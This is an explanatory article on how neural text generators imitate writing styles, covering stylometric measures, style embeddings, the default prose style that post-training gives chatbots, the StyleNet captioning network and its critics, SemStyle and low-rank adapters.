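# How neural text generators imitate writing styles, and their use in fiction and scientific writing

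## What writing style is and how a model learns it

Neural text generators are programs that write using artificial neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. They can imitate a genre, such as romance novels or scientific abstracts, or a single author, such as Shakespeare or a living novelist. Researchers distinguish *style transfer*, which means rewriting an existing text in another style while keeping its content, from *style imitation*, which means writing a new text in the style of a given author or genre. Editors, booksellers and scientific reviewers now have to deal with both kinds of text, and judging them depends on what style is and how to measure it.

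### Style and content

Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, define style as "how something is said". Content is what a text says. The distinction looks clean until one tries it on a sentence:

- The patient died at 4 a.m.
- He slipped away in the small hours, before any of us had woken.
- Old Tom finally croaked last night.

All three sentences report the same death, but the second adds a sleeping household, and "finally" in the third implies that somebody had been waiting. Someone rewriting the third sentence in the style of the first must either drop "finally" and lose that information, or spell it out and lose the terseness. Because word choice conveys attitude, and attitude is partly content, style transfer works with an approximation in which the main facts stay fixed and the rest may change.

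A writer's style can also vary with the topic. As Wegmann and colleagues note, people may write formally about their careers and informally about their hobbies. A program that compares texts by different people can easily learn to recognize their topics while appearing to recognize their styles.

### Counting common words

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, is much older than neural networks, and scholars have used it mostly to determine who wrote a disputed text. They rely most on function words such as "the", "of" and "but", which every text needs whatever its topic. The teaching guide *Z-Scores for Stylometry* explains that writers also use these words unconsciously and find them hard to control.

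The best-known measure is Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows proposed in 2002. The analyst takes the most common words in a collection of texts and works out how often each text uses each word. Every rate then becomes a z-score: subtract the collection's average rate for that word and divide by its standard deviation, the usual spread of the rate from text to text. Delta is the average absolute difference between the z-scores of two texts. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, point out that the collection's average cancels when one z-score is subtracted from another, which leaves a simpler formula:

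Δ(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |p(A) − p(B)| / σ

Here n is the number of words on the list, p is a word's rate in each text, and σ is the standard deviation of that rate. The numbers below are invented.

| Word | Author A, per 1,000 words | Author B, per 1,000 words | Standard deviation | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 62 | 50 | 8 | 1.5 |
| and | 28 | 34 | 6 | 1.0 |
| but | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1.0 |
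| upon | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

The gaps add up to 6.0, and dividing by the number of words, four, gives a Delta of 1.5. "Upon" adds the most to the total. The authors differ by only one and a half uses per thousand words, but that is a large difference in this imaginary collection, where most writers use the word at nearly the same rate. Suppose an unsigned chapter has rates of 60, 30, 5 and 1.7. Its Delta is about 0.4 from author A and 1.1 from author B, so A is the better guess.

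Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the hundred or so most common words from outweighing all the others, as Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015) found in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution*. They tested variants of the measure on 75 novels by 25 authors in each of three languages. The best variant, which compares the angle between two lists of z-scores, grouped most of the novels with others by the same author. These tests used whole novels, though, and a single paragraph may be too short to contain a word like "upon" even once.

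### Style embeddings

For shorter texts, researchers now mostly use a *style embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that texts by the same author lie close together. Wegmann and colleagues trained theirs on 210,000 triples of Reddit posts, each made up of a post, another post by the same person, and a post by a stranger. The network learned to place the first post closer to the second than to the third. It could do this by topic alone if the stranger was discussing something else, so the researchers also tried taking the stranger's post from the same conversation.

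That training helped partly. In their hardest test, the network had to match a sentence either to one in the same style with different content or to one with the same content in a different style. Before the training, it matched by style 5% of the time. The best trained version did so 42% of the time, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. *StyleDistance* (2024) addresses the same problem by having a language model write example sentences that share their content but differ in style, across 40 features of style.

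Embeddings are imperfect, but they do well at *authorship verification*, which means deciding by computation whether two texts have the same author. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) compared six embedding models on Amazon reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people. With the best model, the average distance was 0.20 between two reviews by the same person and 0.37 between reviews by two different people. Given one same-author pair and one different-author pair, the model ranked the same-author pair as closer about 96% of the time. No reviewer in the collection covered the same product category twice, so a shared topic cannot explain the result.

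### How predicting the next word teaches style

A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict the next word or word piece, and it generates text by repeating that prediction. During training, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, given the text so far. The training program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the piece that actually came next more probable. It does this by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log P, where P is the probability the network gave to that piece.

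This procedure has no explicit goal of learning style, but style helps with prediction. For example, "upon" is a likely next word after "I shall do myself the honour of calling" in a Victorian letter, but an unlikely one in a text message. The habits that stylometrists count are regularities like this, and a network that captures them gets a lower loss.

In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch, each on the work of one of eight authors, including Jane Austen and F. Scott Fitzgerald. Each network's training text was 643,041 word pieces long, and the researchers held back one book by its author for testing. They stopped training at a loss of 3.0, which corresponds to giving the right word piece a probability of about 5%. They repeated the procedure ten times with different samples, and each time the network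 trained on a book's author predicted that unseen book best.

Eight famous authors from different periods are easy to tell apart, and a network trained on Melville has surely learned his subjects as well as his style. To address this, the researchers trained networks on the Oz books of L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson, and these networks could still tell the two authors apart in books set elsewhere. In another experiment, the researchers blanked out part of the vocabulary. The networks reliably learned author-specific patterns for all eight authors from the full text, for six from content words alone, for five from function words alone, and for three from parts of speech alone. The style a network learns is thus spread over the whole vocabulary, including the words that reflect subject matter.

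A large commercial model trains on the writing of a vast number of people. The opening of a text is evidence of what kind of text it is, and the model continues with more text of that kind.

### Why chatbots have a default manner

A model trained only to predict the next word is called a *base model*. It continues any text it is given, which makes it a poor assistant, so companies add *post-training*. They usually train the model on sample answers, then on people's choices between competing answers, and often on tasks whose results a program can check. Post-training turns the model into a chatbot and gives it a recognisable prose style.

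Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave models the first 500 words of thousands of human texts, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human author wrote next. OpenAI's GPT-4o used present participle clauses ("leaning on his agility, he dances around the ring") at 5.3 times the human rate. It used nouns built from verbs and adjectives, such as "development" and "robustness", about twice as often as people did. The base versions of Meta's Llama 3 stayed near human rates, while the post-trained versions moved towards this dense, noun-heavy style. Larger models were no closer to human rates than small ones. These models are now old, but *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds the same overuse of participle clauses and such nouns across nearly all the models and kinds of text it covers. *How LLMs Distort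 Our Written Language* (2026) reports that even when people asked only for minimal edits, models cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and increased adjectives by 40 to 87%.

Base and post-trained models differ most starkly in how their writing scores on an *AI-text detector*, a classifier that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, or what share of it. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same human-written openings at similar lengths. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. Since machines wrote both sets, the detector is reacting largely to the style that post-training adds.

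Post-training also narrows the range of styles a model produces. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an open model, OLMo 32B, continue stories from *The New Yorker* at each of four stages of training. The base model's style varied from story to story about six times as much as the human originals did. After training on sample answers, the variation fell to 0.84 of the human level, and after the later stages to about half. The researchers also changed the prompt format after the base stage, so the first drop could be due to the training, the new format or both. The final model continued stories from *The New Yorker*, writing workshops and a public website in almost indistinguishable styles, although the human stories from these three sources differ in style.

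Content becomes less varied along with style. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four chatbots by asking only for a story. Of these, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "keeper" and "lighthouse", and over half had a lighthouse.

The causes of this are only partly understood. One is that people who rate answers favour those a base model was already likely to give, even between equally correct answers. Zhang and colleagues found this bias in 2025 work summarised in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), and call it *typicality bias*. Training on such choices repeatedly rewards conventional phrasing. Simple copying does not explain the lighthouses, because Hamilton and Mimno found any of the eleven words in only 3.8% of the stories in one model's post-training data. The share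 did rise from 3.0% in the sample answers to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the last stage, which fits the idea that a small, favoured set of examples can have an outsized effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also shows that further training on sample texts can widen or narrow a model's range, depending on the model and the data, so the default style is not a fixed limit on what a network can write.

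### Ways to obtain a chosen style

An early method, used in the 2017 captioning system StyleNet, was to give each style its own set of weights inside the network and switch sets to change style. A similar modern method is to add an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights trained for one purpose, to a model that otherwise stays unchanged.

Rewriting systems take a finished text and return it in another style. The simplest training material for them is *parallel data*, pairs of texts with the same content in two styles, such as a play and its modern paraphrase. The network learns to produce one text in each pair from the other. Such pairs are rare because somebody has to write the second version. *Non-parallel data* consists of separate texts in each style, such as a collection of sea stories and a collection of legal opinions. It is plentiful, but it doesn't show which differences are style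 and which are subject. A language model can now supply some of the missing pairs by paraphrasing texts into neutral prose. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) bases an authorship test on this method. It gives a model one text in neutral and original form, then measures how much that example helps the model predict the original form of another text from its neutral paraphrase.

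*Prompting* means asking a model for a style through instructions and sample texts, without changing its weights. It costs almost nothing and needs only a page or two of the target author's writing, but it has to overcome the model's default style. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts, which changes its weights. It needs more text and some technical skill, but it can change the default style itself. Gupta and Ishihara studied prompting because a forger would choose the easier method.

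### Judging the result

A successful style transfer matches the target style, preserves the content, and reads fluently. Researchers commonly check style with a classifier or a style embedding, content with a measure of similarity in meaning, and fluency with a language model's probabilities, and they ask human readers to judge all three.

A system can do well on two of these measures while failing the third. If it returns its input unchanged, it preserves the content and reads well but doesn't change the style. If it answers every request with a real line of Shakespeare, the style and fluency are right but the content is lost. If it sprinkles "thee" and "forsooth" over modern sentences, it may pass a crude style classifier and keep the meaning while producing bad English. A useless system can therefore have a good average over the three scores. Systems that do attempt the task face a milder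 version of the same trade-off, because a bolder rewrite changes more of the source's words, and each change can alter the meaning.

Many papers also report BLEU, a score for word overlap with human reference texts that IBM researchers introduced in 2002 for machine translation. BLEU takes the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. With p₁ to p₄ for the four shares, the formula is

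BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP is a penalty that lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference. The score runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 in many papers.

An invented example shows the trouble with using BLEU for style. Suppose the task is to make "I don't know where the king is now" Shakespearean, and the human reference reads "I know not where the king is now". One system produces "I do not know where the king is now", which is plain modern English. Its four shares are 8/9, 4/8, 3/7 and 2/6, and its BLEU is 0.50. Another produces "I wot not where the king doth bide", which is a fair imitation, but its shares are 5/8, 3/7, 2/6 and 1/5, and its BLEU is 0.37. The system that failed at the task scores higher because most of the words in any sentence serve its content, and BLEU counts a missed "know not" no more heavily than any other phrase. More references would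 reduce the problem, since one of them might contain "wot", but style datasets rarely have more than one. Non-parallel data has no references, and researchers who instead compute BLEU against the input text give the highest possible score to a system that changes nothing.

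## StyleNet: romantic and humorous captions from one network

Image captions are a convenient test of style because the photograph fixes the content, so a reader can check the description whatever its tone. By 2016 neural networks had learned to write plain captions, such as "A dog runs in the grass", from large collections of photographs that people had described. Nobody had a comparable collection of romantic or humorous captions, and paying people to write one for every new style would be expensive. To avoid that expense, Gan, Gan and colleagues proposed a network in *StyleNet* (2017) that learns to describe pictures from ordinary pairs of photograph and caption, learns a style from sentences with no pictures attached, and combines the two when it writes.

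### SentiCap, the forerunner

The closest earlier system wrote captions with a positive or negative sentiment. Mathews, Xie and He (2015), in *SentiCap*, ran two caption-writing networks side by side, one trained on 413,000 neutral captions and the other adapted to between 2,000 and 3,000 captions with the chosen sentiment. For every word, a small switch computed a weight γ between 0 and 1 and used it to mix the two networks' predictions:

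P(word) = (1 − γ) × P₀(word) + γ × P₁(word)

P₀ is the word's probability under the neutral network, and P₁ is its probability under the sentiment network. To train the switch, the researchers had to mark which words carried the sentiment. They listed 1,027 positive and 436 negative adjective-noun pairs, such as "clever trick" and "dead man", and paid people to work these pairs into existing captions.

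Judges found 88.4% of the network's positive captions more positive than a neutral caption of the same picture, and 84.6% at least as descriptive. The crudest baseline, which put the most common positive adjective in front of a random noun in a neutral caption, scored almost as well on positivity (84.8%) and better on descriptiveness (95.0%). The network had a clearer lead on negative sentiment, with 72.5% against 61.4%. One adjective can make a caption cheerful, but making it romantic or funny takes more. Gan and colleagues considered word-by-word labels too expensive to extend to new styles.

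### How an LSTM writes a caption

StyleNet builds on the standard captioning design of its time. An image-recognition network turns the photograph into a list of 2,048 numbers, and a matrix reduces these to 300. A second network, an *LSTM* (long short-term memory), then writes the caption. Most text generators before about 2018 used LSTMs, which read one word at a time and keep a memory of earlier words.

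At each step the LSTM works with three lists of numbers: x, the 300 numbers that represent the latest word; h, the 512 numbers it put out at the previous step; and c, its memory, also 512 numbers. From these it computes

- an input gate, i = sigmoid(W₁x + R₁h)
- a forget gate, f = sigmoid(W₂x + R₂h)
- an output gate, o = sigmoid(W₃x + R₃h)
- a candidate for the memory, g = tanh(W₄x + R₄h)

The W matrices act on the current word, and the recurrent R matrices act on the previous output. The sigmoid function squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1, so a gate sets how much of each entry passes through, while tanh squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1. The new memory is f × c + i × g, multiplied entry by entry, which keeps part of the old memory and adds part of the candidate. The new output is o times the new memory. A final matrix turns that output into a score for every word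 in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The network receives the photograph only once, at the first step, in place of a word. Its memory must then carry the information from the photograph through the later steps. When the caption so far is "A dog runs through the", the memory should still hold enough of that information to make "grass" more probable than "snow".

An ordinary LSTM uses the same weights for grammar, vocabulary and style, so it has no separate part that users can swap to change the tone.

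### One matrix becomes three

Gan and colleagues created such a part by replacing each of the four W matrices with a product of three:

W = U S V

All styles share U, V, the word vectors, the recurrent matrices and the output matrix, but each style has its own S. The researchers reasoned that W feeds in the current word and so affects content and style directly, whereas the recurrent matrices mainly capture long-range grammar. They called this design a *factored LSTM*. The division is rough because grammar is also part of style. The small networks that Stropkay and colleagues trained could pick up some authors' habits from parts of speech alone.

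Factoring increases the number of input weights. A plain W turns 300 numbers into 512, so it holds 512 × 300 = 153,600 weights, and all four hold 614,400. Gan and colleagues set the width of S to 512, so each S holds 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights, and one style's four S matrices hold 1,048,576, more than the plain matrices they help to replace. For three styles (factual, romantic and humorous), the factored version needs about 4.8 million input weights, counting U and V, while three separate sets of plain W would need 1.8 million. S would have to be narrower than 392 to hold fewer weights than a plain W, and later adapters do use very small matrices. The advantage of StyleNet is that all styles share the same word vectors, recurrent matrices and output matrix, which the network learns from far more text than any one style supplies.

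Because S is 512 × 512, it can also turn the fixed U and V into any input matrix, provided U has an inverse and the 300 columns of V are independent, as is almost always true of matrices that start from random numbers. The shape of S therefore doesn't restrict it to style. Whether a factor holds style or content depends on what it can learn during training, and the same group has used factoring for content too. Their poster *Controllable Visual Captioning* presents StyleNet beside a related network that uses factoring to give each of 1,000 content tags, such as "baby" or "toothbrush", its own version of the weights. Changing "toothbrush" to "pizza" in the list of tags makes the network describe a baby with a piece of pizza in his mouth.

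### Training on pictures and sentences in turn

StyleNet's training alternates between two tasks, with one full pass through the data for each. In the captioning task, the LSTM receives a photograph and learns to predict its factual caption word by word. This pass adjusts U, V, the recurrent matrices, the word vectors and the factual S. In the style task, the LSTM starts from random noise instead of a photograph and learns to predict romantic sentences, and only the romantic S changes. Humorous sentences train the humorous S in the same way. Both tasks use the cross-entropy loss, and training converged after about 30 passes.

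Only S changes while the network trains on romantic sentences, so S has to capture whatever distinguishes them from factual captions, including their style and any difference in subject.

To caption a new photograph, the user picks a style, and the program loads the matching S and feeds in the picture. It keeps the five most probable partial captions at each step and returns the best complete one. The romantic S was trained with noise in place of pictures, so the design relies on the shared weights to make the caption describe the photograph, which is its weakest point.

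### FlickrStyle10K

To train and test the network, the researchers took 10,000 photographs from Flickr30K, a collection in which each picture already had five factual captions. They first asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write a romantic and a humorous caption for each picture, but the workers often wrote remarks unrelated to it. SentiCap's makers had the same problem with what they called "overly long, imaginative captions". Gan and colleagues then showed workers a factual caption and asked them to revise it, which kept the new captions relevant to the picture. Three other workers checked each caption for style.

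They used 7,000 pictures for training, 2,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing. Each training picture has one caption per style, and each test picture has five, each by a different person. Because people wrote the captions by editing factual ones, a romantic sentence in this collection is usually a factual one with a few words added.

### The original results

Gan and colleagues compared StyleNet with four other systems. A standard LSTM captioner and Microsoft's commercial CaptionBot wrote only factual captions. The third system was the standard captioner, trained further on the styled sentences. The fourth, the multi-task baseline, alternated between pictures and styled sentences during training, as StyleNet does, but used an ordinary LSTM. The table gives BLEU-4, the word-overlap score, on a scale from 0 to 100.

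| System | Romantic captions | Humorous captions |
|---|---|---|
| CaptionBot | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| Standard captioner | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Standard captioner, fine-tuned | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| Multi-task baseline | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| StyleNet with factual S | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| StyleNet with matching S | 10.4 | 10.1 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for the design. Both come from the same network, and swapping only S raises the score by 2.7 points for romance and 2.4 for humour. The gains over the multi-task baseline are smaller, at 0.9 and 1.3 points.

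The researchers did not score romantic captions against humorous references, so we can't tell from the table whether the romantic S learned romance or just learned to add a fanciful phrase, as both sets of captions do. They also did not try a network with a separate plain W for each style. Since a wide S can reproduce any W, that simpler network might have performed as well.

Word overlap is also weak evidence of style, as the "I know not" example showed. In *Improving Image Captioning by Mimicking Human Reformulation Feedback at Inference-time*, Berger, Abend and colleagues (2025) scored plain captions from BLIP, a strong captioner with no training in style, against the humorous references in the same collection. BLIP got 73.9 on CIDEr, an overlap score that gives more weight to rarer phrases, while the best of three systems built to write humorous captions got 56.6. Because an accurate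 but dull caption can outscore a funny one, Berger and colleagues asked human judges about style and faithfulness separately.

For each picture, Gan and colleagues showed judges four captions in random order and asked only which was the most attractive to post with the picture on social media. StyleNet's romantic captions received 45.2% of the votes and its humorous ones 40.6%, compared with 7.8% for CaptionBot and 6.4% for the standard captioner.

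StyleNet supplied two of the four options, so random choice would have given it 50% of the votes. It got 85.8%, which shows a real preference. But the other two options came from factual systems, so the vote mainly shows that people would rather post a fanciful caption than a flat one. The vote could have tested the factored LSTM itself if the options had included the multi-task baseline. The judges also did not say whether the captions were accurate, or whether they found them romantic or funny.

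In a similar vote on video clips, StyleNet received 82.8%, compared with the two thirds expected by chance. The result is still interesting because the network was trained on styled captions of photographs but none of videos. One example shows the limits of the humour: "A man is playing guitar but runs way."

### Other groups' tests of StyleNet

Three groups later rebuilt StyleNet to compare it with their own systems, and it did badly each time. These groups had little reason to tune a rival system carefully, so each result deserves some caution, but the three results agree.

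In *"Factual" or "Emotional"*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained on 6,000 of the 7,000 pictures that Gan and colleagues had released. They made the task easier by giving StyleNet the pictures that belonged to the styled captions. Its BLEU-4 was 3.5 for romance and 3.9 for humour. The fine-tuned standard captioner scored 4.6 and 4.3, and the captioner with no training in style scored 4.4 and 4.2. All these scores are lower than the original ones because each test picture now had one styled reference instead of five. That change should not affect the order of the systems, but StyleNet, which had ranked first of these three, now ranked last.

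Chen and colleagues also criticize StyleNet for applying the same S to every word of a caption, although "dog" and "grass" depend more on the picture and "lover" depends more on the style. SentiCap's switch could shift between the two mid-sentence.

In *MSCap*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested StyleNet with the styled sentences kept separate from their pictures, as the original method requires, and took the factual image-caption pairs from a different collection. A style classifier labelled 37.8% of StyleNet's romantic captions as romantic and 41.9% of its humorous ones as humorous. It also gave those labels to about a quarter of the plain captioner's output, so the real gain was around 15 percentage points. StyleNet's captions described the pictures much less well, with CIDEr falling from 33.0 for the plain captioner to 7.2 for romance, and from 33.5 to 11.3 for humour.

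The hardest test of StyleNet used styled text that wasn't written to describe photographs. In *SemStyle*, Mathews, Xie and He (2018) trained StyleNet's styled part on sentences from romance novels, after making small changes so that the training would converge. They measured relevance with SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in human captions. With its factual S, the network scored 0.135, close to the 0.154 of an ordinary captioner. With the S trained on novels, it scored 0.010, so its captions barely described the picture, and even then a classifier found the style in only 41.5% of them. Their system, SemStyle, scored 0.144 on the same task.

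This casts doubt on the claim that StyleNet learns a style from any text without pictures. In the original experiment, this text consisted of styled captions for the same 7,000 training photographs. Workers had made those captions by editing factual ones. The network never received a picture and its styled caption together, but the sentences had the vocabulary, length and subjects of captions. Mathews and colleagues, who class StyleNet among the systems that need styled pairs, suggest that its factored weights suit small edits and cannot handle the larger differences between a caption and a novel. That would explain the failure on the novels, but not the poor scores that Chen and colleagues got with the original captions. StyleNet's original advantage may have depended on details of the implementation.

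### Invented facts

In StyleNet's published examples, the romantic and humorous captions describe the scene and then give a motive that no photograph could show. For one image, the plain caption is "A dog runs in the grass" and the romantic one is "A dog runs through the grass to meet his lover". The humorous version has the dog "in search of the missing bones". In other examples, a boy jumps into a pool "to get rid of mosquitoes", and a man rides his bike round a track "to avoid being late for dating".

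Much of this is content rather than style, since StyleNet's romantic captions are romantic almost entirely because of the stories they add. "The dog bounded through the tall, sweet grass" would describe only the dog and the grass, whereas "to meet his lover" adds a second dog and a love affair. SentiCap had tried to prevent such additions by limiting its captions to what an outside viewer could say without knowing the story behind the picture.

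Both the data and the training encourage StyleNet to invent details that are not in the photograph. Workers who had to make a factual sentence romantic found it easiest to add a purpose for the action. The network then learned from their sentences without seeing the pictures, so the loss rewarded phrases common in romantic captions, whether or not they matched the photograph.

"To meet his lover" seems to be a stock phrase in the collection. Chen and colleagues' system, which has a different design but learned from the same captions, also produces it. Guo and colleagues' system does too, and describes a baby elephant "running through the grass to meet his lover".

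The stock phrases may also explain a later result. In *Probing the Limits of Stylistic Alignment in Vision-Language Models*, Farajidizaji, Gupta and Raina (2025) used a small general-purpose vision-language model to caption these photographs in each style. A classifier accepted 11.0% of the humorous captions and 0.6% of the romantic ones. Fine-tuning on the collection's captions raised these figures to 46.6% and 43.3%. Training the model to favour styled captions over factual ones produced 97.5% for humour but 41.9% for romance. A tenth of the training data was enough to reach peak performance.

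Farajidizaji and colleagues conclude that the model's size limits what it can learn. But the classifier was trained on FlickrStyle10K, so it may have rejected captions that lacked the collection's usual phrases, even if most readers would accept them as romantic. The fact that such a small sample was enough also suggests that the collection's captions follow a formula.

Some of StyleNet's captions misdescribe the picture. For one photograph, the factual S gives "A snowboarder in the air", while the romantic S gives a man doing a trick "on a skateboard to show his courage". For another, a dirt bike in one caption becomes a bicycle in the other. At least one caption in each pair must be wrong, and the researchers chose these examples to print. An invented lover does little harm in the caption of a holiday photograph, but blind people also use captions and cannot check them against the picture.

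People also lose some accuracy when they write with feeling. Before training SentiCap, its makers had judges rate from 1 to 4 how well human-written captions described their pictures. Captions that workers had made positive scored 0.08 lower than neutral ones, a negligible difference, while those made negative scored 0.73 lower.

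## Systems that followed StyleNet, from novel-trained captions to style adapters

StyleNet was trained on romantic sentences with random noise in place of a picture, so this training did not reward it for keeping to given content. Several later captioning systems tried to fix this while still letting users switch between styles. SemStyle, published by Mathews and colleagues in 2018, reduces the photograph to a short list of words before writing the styled caption.

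### SemStyle's list of terms

SemStyle consists of two networks. The term generator turns a photograph into an ordered list of terms, and the language generator turns the list into a sentence. For a picture of a dog running across a lawn, the list might be "dog (noun), self-motion, grass (noun)", and the sentence might be "The dog bounded through the fresh grass."

To train the two networks, the researchers needed a way to convert any sentence into such a list. They used three rules:

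- Drop function words, pronouns, numbers, adjectives, adverbs and punctuation.
- Reduce the remaining words to their dictionary forms and label each with its part of speech.
- Replace each verb with a *frame*, a broad category of event from a database called FrameNet. "Sitting", "parked" and "leaning" all become "placing".

The term generator learned from ordinary photographs whose captions had been converted to terms. The language generator learned from text alone. It received the terms from a sentence in a novel and learned to reproduce the sentence. The rules had removed the tense, the adjectives and the exact verb, so the generator had to learn to supply them as a novelist would.

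SemStyle's captions match the picture better than StyleNet's because its network learned to use the terms it is given. In training, every term in a list came from the sentence the network had to produce, so using the terms lowered the loss. The network still uses them when the list comes from a photograph, and about 95% of the terms from the term generator appear in the finished caption. StyleNet's romantic weights were trained without an input of this kind.

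The rules also discard some content. "Two black dogs" and "a white dog" both become "dog", so the language generator has to guess the number and colour. The word "fresh" in the example is also a guess.

SemStyle's styled text came from 1,567 romance novels containing 9.3 million sentences. Mathews and colleagues kept sentences of 4 to 20 words that contained at least one of the 300 most frequent content words in photo captions. From the remaining 2.5 million, they chose 578,717, favouring those with the most common caption words. They trained the language generator on these sentences and a similar number of factual captions, adding a marker to each input list to show which kind of sentence should follow. SemStyle therefore has no separate style weights, and users switch style by changing the marker, which is a single input word.

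### How well SemStyle worked

Mathews and colleagues compared SemStyle with several other systems, including two that also drew on romance novels. One, a retrieval system, picked the sentence from the novels that best matched the list of terms. The other, a 2015 program called neural-storyteller, represented factual captions as numbers, shifted the numbers towards those typical of romance novels, and wrote a passage from the result. Relevance in the table is the SPICE score.

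| System | Relevance (SPICE) | Classifier finds the novels' style | Judges say it could be part of a story about the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain captioner | 0.154 | 0.1% | 6.2% |
| StyleNet | 0.010 | 41.5% | not tested |
| Neural-storyteller | 0.057 | 98.3% | 52.6% |
| Retrieval | 0.088 | 94.5% | 55.5% |
| SemStyle | 0.144 | 58.9% | 41.9% |

SemStyle is the only styled system in the table that comes close to the plain captioner on relevance, but its style is weaker as a result. Human judges, who rated 300 captions from each system tested, also found the two close on relevance. On a scale from 1 to 4 for how well a caption described its picture, SemStyle averaged 2.97 and the plain captioner 2.95. The researchers left StyleNet out of the human tests because its automatic scores were so low.

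The judges assessed style by whether a caption could be part of a story, because most sentences in a romance novel don't look romantic out of context. The results therefore show that SemStyle learned a storytelling style, but not that it learned a romantic one. A typical caption, "The woman stepped underneath her umbrella and walked in the rain", is in the past tense and uses "the woman" where a captioner would write "a woman".

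When the researchers gave the language generator raw words instead of processed terms, relevance stayed about the same, but the share of captions in the novels' style fell from 58.9% to 40.7%, because a list that retains more style leaves the network less to add. Training on novels alone raised that share from 58.9% to 77.0% but lowered the share of captions that judges found clear and accurate from 43.8% to 34.7%.

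### Three other ways to separate style

The style-factual LSTM of Chen and colleagues has two full groups of weights, W for facts and S for style, and mixes them afresh at every word:

weights used = g × S + (1 − g) × W

A small sub-network computes g, between 0 and 1, from what the LSTM has written so far. SentiCap's switch needed people to mark the emotional words, whereas this one learns from the captions alone. Its values look sensible, since they are high for "lover" and "courage" and low for "person" and "cup". Word overlap improved only slightly, with BLEU-4 at 4.9 for both humour and romance, against 4.3 and 4.6 for the fine-tuned standard captioner. A second change penalised the network for departing from its own factual predictions on words that had little to do with style. This did more to keep humorous captions accurate, raising their CIDEr score against factual captions from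 28.2 to 34.2.

A separate team, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Stylish Image Description Generation via Domain Layer Norm*, put style in a much smaller place. Layer normalisation is a routine step that keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range. It subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation σ, then applies a learned gain g and shift b:

output = g × (a − μ) / σ + b

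Each style has its own gains and shifts, and all styles share the rest of the LSTM. In a network as wide as StyleNet, the gains and shifts for the four gate computations would come to 4 × 2 × 512 = 4,096 numbers, compared with over a million in one style's S matrices. However, when the team added further styles to a trained network, each style also got its own word vectors and output matrix, which are far larger than the gains and shifts. As in SemStyle, the styled training included content, because the network had to rebuild each passage from a numerical summary. The system scored 0.058 on SPICE for romance and 0.065 for humour, while StyleNet scored 0.005 for both. StyleNet's descriptions passed the style classifier almost every time but had almost nothing to do with the pictures.

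Mohamad Nezami, Dras and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Generating Stylized Image Captions via Adversarial Training*, introduced ATTEND-GAN, a captioner that uses *attention* and *adversarial training*. With attention, it weighs 49 regions of the picture before generating each word, whereas StyleNet received the picture only once. In adversarial training, another network learns to distinguish human captions from generated ones and rewards the captioner for captions it classifies as human. On SentiCap's positive and negative captions, ATTEND-GAN averaged 56.6 on BLEU-1, the single-word version of BLEU, against 50.4 for the style-factual LSTM.

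Most of that gain is unrelated to style. The same captioner scored 55.8 before it trained on any emotional captions, helped by attention and a stronger image-recognition network. Adversarial training mainly added variety. In positive captions, the four most common adjectives fell from 72% to 62% of the adjectives counted. But their share rose slightly in negative captions, from 48% to 51%.

### Low-rank adapters

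Modern language models are far too large for anyone to keep a full copy for each style. The usual solution is the *low-rank adapter*, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed as a cheap way to fine-tune a model for many tasks. It leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W turns n numbers into m numbers, then A has r rows and n columns, and B has m rows and r columns. The *rank* r is small, often 8. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

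*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives typical sizes of 4,096 for m and n and 8 for r. The full matrix then has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, and the adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many. The reduction over a whole model is larger if only some of its matrices get an adapter. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions, stored as one shared copy of the model and a hundred adapters, would take up 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

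These adapters did about as well as full fine-tuning at writing database queries, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and summarising conversations. Even a rank of 1 was nearly enough for the first two tasks. Hu and colleagues warn that a bigger change, such as teaching the model a new language, could need a much higher rank.

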